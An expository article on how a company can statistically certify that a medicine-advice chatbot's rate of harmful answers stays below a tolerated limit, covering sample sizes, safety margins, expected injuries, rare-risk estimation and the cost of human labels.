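A cut-off of −2 withholds only 6% of answers and seems to meet the target, but 2 harmful answers in 3,750 are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7 per 1,000. The company therefore picks −4 and accepts that 15% of questions will go to a pharmacist.

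As in conformal risk control, only the order of the scores matters here.

The same steps work for a limit on the average score in constrained training. The company would train a separate policy at each of several limits, have people label answers from each, and choose among them. This takes more labels because the policies give different answers.

### Testing it on fresh answers

Because the company chose −4 on the strength of those 3,400 clean answers, it needs new questions for the test.

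If a share $p$ of the released answers is harmful, a sample of $n$ independent answers contains no harmful one with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If people find no harmful answers among $n$, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, Kaur calculates that the sample must contain 2,995 answers. The company therefore needs about 3,000 released answers, and at a cut-off of −4 it must ask about 3,530 questions to get them.

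A policy whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing this test. The chance is 22% at half that rate and 74% at a tenth of it. The company can give good policies a better chance of passing by planning a larger test. With 4,750 answers it can allow one harmful answer, and with 6,300 it can allow two.

A company has to decide on the sample size before testing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends collecting a larger sample whenever the confidence interval overlaps the threshold. This is reasonable if the calculation allows for the extra attempt. Otherwise, the company can keep testing until it passes. If it tests ten policies that all have a true rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

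Chittepu and colleagues published the closest procedure to this one, but they test the average learned score, not labelled harm.

#### Counting independent answers

The rule of three assumes that the answers are independent. Many test sets consist of a few hundred templates with small variations, and a model that handles one version badly will tend to handle the others badly too. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the sample size by

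$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The company's 3,000 answers would then be worth about 1,580, and the upper bound would be about 1.9 per 1,000 instead of 1. Kaur describes this use of the correction as a rough approximation.

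For its report on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one answer worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates from this that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would do so. But users are exposed to individual answers, and nobody outside the company can work out how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine such reports from AI companies, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested.

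#### How much proof is enough?

The 95% confidence level is a convention. Kaur proposes basing the standard of proof on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe policy 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Before the test, the regulator thinks harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely. A clean test must then shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100, which takes 9,204 labels instead of the 2,995 needed for 95% confidence.

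### Adding a margin

A clean result on 3,000 answers accounts only for sampling error, not for questions that change next month, dangerous advice that the pharmacists miss, or users who reword a question until they get an answer.

To cover these, the company divides the tolerated rate by a safety factor of 10, which is meaningful because the rate has a true zero, and requires a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. By Kaur's calculation, the test now needs 29,956 labels, and the system fails if any of the labeled answers is harmful.

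The factor of 10 has no better basis than the toxicologists' factor of 100, but the company can replace parts of it with measurements. If senior pharmacists recheck a sample and find that the ordinary labels catch 80% of harmful answers, missed harm accounts for a factor of 1.25, leaving a factor of 8 for everything else. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* also calls for a margin, by placing the threshold where harm becomes "substantial" rather than "severe", but gives no method for calculating how large the margin should be.

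### From a rate to expected harm

The chatbot answers 200,000 medicine questions a day. At the tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000, up to 20 of those answers are harmful. If one in 50 harmful answers leads to an injury, the company should expect up to 0.4 injuries a day, or about 150 a year. Whoever set the tolerated rate needs to see this figure, because 1 in 10,000 sounds much smaller than 150 injuries a year.

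*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of multiplication for deliberate misuse. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and by the harm a success causes, then subtracts the harm that would have occurred without AI. A further multiplier for the form of release is 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's servers, and can be higher for one that anyone can download and modify. For cyberattacks, the starting estimate is $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

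Their method accounts for exposure, unlike limits on learned scores. But they describe most of their inputs as illustrative assumptions, whereas the medicine company can measure its rate of harmful answers directly. The company's least reliable number is the one in 50, which it could check only by using injury reports or following up with users.

The calculation also works backwards. If the company wants at most $H$ harmful answers a day among $N$, it needs about

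$$n = \frac{3N}{H}$$

labels with no harmful answer among them. For 20 harmful answers among 200,000, this is 30,000 labels. If use grows to 200 million answers a day and the company still wants no more than 20 harmful ones, it needs 30 million labels, which nobody will pay for. Long before that, the company has to accept more harmful answers in total or find another kind of evidence.

### When to do it again

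The company records the cut-off with the versions of the scorer and the policy, the labelling instructions, the source of the prompts and the dates. Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish the scoring date and the scored texts so that others can rescore the texts.

Changing the scorer takes the least work of any change, provided that the pharmacists labelled the withheld answers in the test as well as the released ones. The labels describe the answers themselves, so they stay valid when the scores change. The company can score both labelled samples with the new model, choose a new cut-off on the original 4,000 answers and check it on the test answers. These answers must not have been used to train the new scorer, and the new cut-off must release enough of them for the test.

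A new policy needs new labels because it gives different answers. A change in users also calls for new labels, for example if a hospital starts to offer the chatbot to patients who take many medicines at once. Scoring a control set again will reveal a change in the scorer, but not in the policy or the users, so the company also has to watch what people ask and label a few hundred fresh answers every month.

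As use grows, the same measured rate means more injuries. The company should repeat that calculation whenever traffic doubles, say, and reconsider whether the rate is acceptable.

### Rare catastrophes

Counting harmful answers can't establish that a catastrophic answer is rare enough, because showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million labels. Kaur calculates that with at most 100,000 labels, the method stops working below a harm rate of about 1 in 70,000. For any rate lower than that, finding no harmful answers can't double the odds that the true rate is half that rate.

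Several methods reduce the number of samples needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it. For a given prompt, this matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, an automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and the method can miss harms that the unsafe version rarely produces. The researchers also found many prompts that looked safe after one answer but led to a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts.

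*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts in a small test to the most dangerous ones in a much larger set. In extrapolations from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. It can warn a growing company of future risks, but a tenfold error is too large for certifying a limit.

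*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers to prove a lower bound on their probability. Such a bound can show that a policy breaks a limit, but not that it meets one.

Skilled attackers may provide better evidence than more prompts. Kaur gives the example of a team that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If this team's campaign against a model fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. The team can only learn those percentages by trying its methods on models already known to be dangerous or safe, and companies almost never report such trials. A campaign counts as a single test, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because each attempt builds on the last.

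Companies can combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that engineering standards for cars and aircraft software specify how rigorous the evidence must be for a given level of risk. No such standard exists for the most capable AI models, so developers decide for themselves how rigorous their evidence must be. Capability thresholds are the usual substitute for a measured risk, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they often neglect outside factors such as who might want to attack.

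Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. A company in that position should say so, and shouldn't present a clean result on a few hundred test prompts as proof of safety.

### The cost of labels

If three pharmacists each label the same 3,000 answers at two minutes per answer, the work takes 300 hours in total. At $100 an hour this costs $30,000, and the test with the tenfold margin costs $300,000. A large AI company can easily afford both, but a small company or a university group probably can't afford the larger test. The test also has to be paid for again with every new policy.

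An automated judge can replace most of the human labels when failures are common. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) have people label a small set of answers to estimate how often the judge catches failures and how often it raises false alarms. They then correct the judge's verdicts on a much larger set, allowing for uncertainty in both rates. One of their comparisons uses 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a tolerated failure rate of 25%. Because they had to estimate the judge's error rates, their test was clearly weaker than it would have been with the exact rates.

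When harms are rare, correcting for a judge's errors can take far more human labels than measuring the harm rate directly. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 1% of the answers from a perfectly safe policy and 1.089% from a policy that gives one harmful answer in 1,000. To tell these two rates apart, people would have to label roughly 34,000 harmless answers to estimate the false alarm rate alone, whereas labelling the policy's answers directly would take only 3,000 labels.

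Other ways of reducing the number of labels have the same problem. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses an automated judge only for high-confidence cases and passes the rest to people. This keeps the judge's error rate below a chosen level, but even a 1% error rate is ten times the harm rate in question. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses methods from school testing to pick the most informative prompts. About ten of them can reproduce a model's score on several safety benchmarks, which reduces the evaluation needed by 97–99%. This is useful for comparing models, but ten harmless answers to random prompts would only show that the harm rate is below 26%.

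To show that harm is rare, people have to check many answers that were scored as harmless, since any missed harm is among them. Companies could share the cost by paying an independent body to keep a panel of labellers. A company that can't afford 3,000 labels can still publish the bound that its labels support, such as 1 in 100 if it has 300 labels and none of them found harm.

### Harms of different severity

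The example counts a day in hospital and a death each as one harmful answer. The company could weight deaths more heavily and add everything up, but it would then have to decide how many days in hospital are as bad as a death. Anterola and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing a separate unit for each kind of risk. This lets them add up the damage from different cyberattacks, but not compare it with the deaths from a disease.

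Separate limits work better than a weighted total. The company might tolerate minor harm in 1 answer in 100, harm that needs treatment in 1 in 1,000 and life-threatening advice in 1 in 100,000. One sample can test all three limits, but it must be large enough for the strictest, which here means 300,000 answers. Separate limits therefore remove the need to compare severities only if the most serious harms are common enough to count.

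### Working up to the limit

Once a company has an official limit of 1 in 1,000, it has no reason to do better. It may even loosen a policy that is safer than required to make it more helpful.

The test discourages this to some extent. A policy right at the limit fails 19 times out of 20, so a company that wants to pass reliably has to stay well below it. Regulators can also apply the rule of "as low as reasonably practicable" below the limit. A company might instead train its model on the test prompts, so Kaur wants independent bodies to hold them and control access.

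None of these measures stops a company from causing as much harm as the limit permits, so a regulator who would be unhappy to see every company at 1 in 1,000 should set a lower rate.
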